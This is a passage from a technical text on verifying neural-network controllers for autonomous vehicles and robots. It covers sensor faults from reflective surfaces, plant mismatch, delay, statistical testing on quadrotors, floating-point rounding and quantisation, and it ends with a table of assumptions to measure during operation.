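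On the real car, reflective surfaces deflected some of the rays. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that the resulting readings look like gaps in the walls. The car crashed less often when Ivanov and colleagues covered the surfaces. About 90 per cent of those runs were safe, and sensor faults that the team could not eliminate caused the remaining crashes.

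These crashes happened because the sensor model assumed that every ray returned the distance to the nearest wall, not because the reachable sets were miscalculated. A larger allowance for noise would hardly have helped, because a gap can change a reading by metres in a hallway where the required clearance is 30 centimetres. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the unsafe behaviour by adding similar faults to their simulation, but they could not train a network that withstood them.

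### Plant mismatch, delay and sampling

Errors in the plant model use up the same margin. In the lane example, a growth factor of 1.25 instead of 1.2 takes up to 0.05 of it. If the steering delivers 10 per cent less than the command, and commands can reach 1.2, the shortfall takes up to another 0.12. With 0.2 for imitation and 0.1 for sensing, the total is 0.47, which is still within teacher A's margin of 0.6.

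To measure the mismatch between the model and the real plant, the developer records the plant's states and actions and compares each next state with the model's prediction. In *RampoNN*, Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025) search control software for faults with physical consequences. They assume a bound on this prediction error, but in practice someone has to establish it. At 50 updates per second, ten minutes of operation contain 30,000 predictions, so a bound that holds 99.99 per cent of the time would fail about three times.

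A delay acts like a state error as large as the distance the plant moves in the meantime. Teacher A can move the vehicle from 1 to 0.2 in one step, so a delay of one step can cause a state error of 0.8, more than the 0.67 it can tolerate. With this delay, the closed loop becomes

x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k − 0.9x_{k−1} + w_k.

The vehicle now swings from side to side, and pushes that match the swings can move it from the centre out of the lane in 18 steps. Teacher B has no error margin but would keep the vehicle in the lane from the same start, because its weaker correction does not cause these swings. The error margin therefore does not reliably indicate how much delay a controller can tolerate.

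The developer can include the delay in the plant model by adding the previous measurement as an extra state variable, and then repeat the proof. Alternatively, the developer can predict what the state will be when the action takes effect and give the student this prediction. The prediction error then counts as a state error.

The sampling period also needs checking. The racing car's model used ten updates per second, so at full speed the car travelled 24 centimetres between updates. If the computer missed one update, the car would cover most of the 30-centimetre clearance required along its path before it could react.

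### From statistical verification to hardware

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) accept a statistical guarantee and test whether it carries over to real machines. They train a network in simulation on a small region of starting states and test it on new random scenarios. If the network passes every test, they have 99 per cent confidence that it fails in at most 1 per cent of scenarios, and they enlarge the region and repeat. If it fails a test, they add that scenario to the training data.

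The final regions were 6 times as large as the mathematically certified region of a linear controller for a pole on a cart, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. The quadrotor's ratio is larger only because it has twelve state variables instead of four. In both cases, the final region was about 1.57 times as wide in each direction on average.

Curcio and colleagues compared their networks with the linear controller on a real quadrotor, with and without a powerful fan blowing at it. All the controllers ran at 50 updates per second, as in simulation. The linear controller was the only one with a mathematical proof, but it failed when the fan was on. Curcio and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to model mismatch. The proof was for a linear model and left out the remaining dynamics and the disturbance. The statistically tested networks completed the course, and the one trained with sensor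 and actuator noise followed it most closely.

These results support testing on a realistic simulator over proving safety for a model that is too simple, but the 1 per cent figure applies to the simulated scenarios, not to the real machine. Networks from the first training stage had passed the same statistical test on the smaller region, yet one failed to stabilise the pole, and both quadrotor versions failed to complete the course in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues leave a closer link to real-world guarantees for future work.

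### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat the network's weights and outputs as real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when the computer works from left to right, because it can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. If it subtracts first, the answer is 1.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output while its bounds exclude the output that the deployed network computes. Many verifiers account for their own rounding, but this does not solve the problem, because the deployed network may use a different precision or add numbers in a different order. On a graphics processor, the order can change from one run to the next.

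Researchers tested eight verifiers, including versions of CROWN, on image classifiers deliberately built to react to deployment differences such as a change in numerical precision. Every verifier missed unsafe behaviour in at least two of the networks. One network classified 98 per cent of the test images correctly at one precision and almost none at the other. A developer who installs a network from an untrusted supplier should therefore not rely on a proof about the output it would give without rounding.

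Rounding usually has a small effect on an ordinary student, and the developer can bound it. Adding n products in single precision gives an error of at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, regardless of the order of addition. For a neuron with 100 inputs and a sum of 10, this is about 0.00006. Later layers can amplify this error by at most their Lipschitz constants, but they also add rounding errors of their own. The voltage converter student of Schwan and colleagues had an error of 0.073 against a margin of 0.1, so a rounding error of this size would not matter. It could matter for a proof with no slack, or for a collision avoidance network whose two best scores are almost equal.

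Szász and colleagues note that the usual bounding methods cover the deployed network if they follow its exact order of operations, precision and rounding rules. This requires a computer that always performs the operations in the same order. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same gap for Lipschitz-based certificates. If the network has a finite list of possible inputs, as in the rounded system of Bak and Tran, the developer can run the network on every input using the on-board computer.

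Quantisation, which stores the weights with a few bits to save memory and time, causes larger errors. If a developer rounds teacher B's gain of 0.3 to the nearest multiple of 1/8, it becomes 0.25, and the vehicle can move from 1 to 1.05. The developer should therefore treat a quantised network as a new student and bound its error again. However, Szász and colleagues consider fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error, a possible route to proofs that hold for the deployed network.

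### Measurements before and during operation

The developer should compare the largest measured value, not the average, with each limit and leave a margin for larger values that the tests missed. A new sensor, a heavier load or a software update makes the old measurements unreliable.

| Assumption | Measurement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The state estimate is accurate | Difference from an independent reference, including in poor light and near reflective surfaces | The state error δ in the proof |
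| The image model covers real images | Distance from each test image to the closest generated one | The image distance in the proof |
| Operation resembles the statistical tests | Logged starting states and disturbances | The distribution used for testing |
| Manipulation stays within the error bound | Disagreement between independent sensors at every update | The largest disagreement that δ allows |
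| The plant follows its model | Difference between predicted and measured next states, across loads and wear | The share of the disturbance bound reserved for mismatch |
| Actions take effect on time | Time from measurement to actuator movement, and number of missed updates | The delay and sampling period in the verified model |
| The computer reproduces the verified network | Outputs of the installed software against a high-precision calculation, with a rounding bound for untested inputs | The margin left after all other errors |
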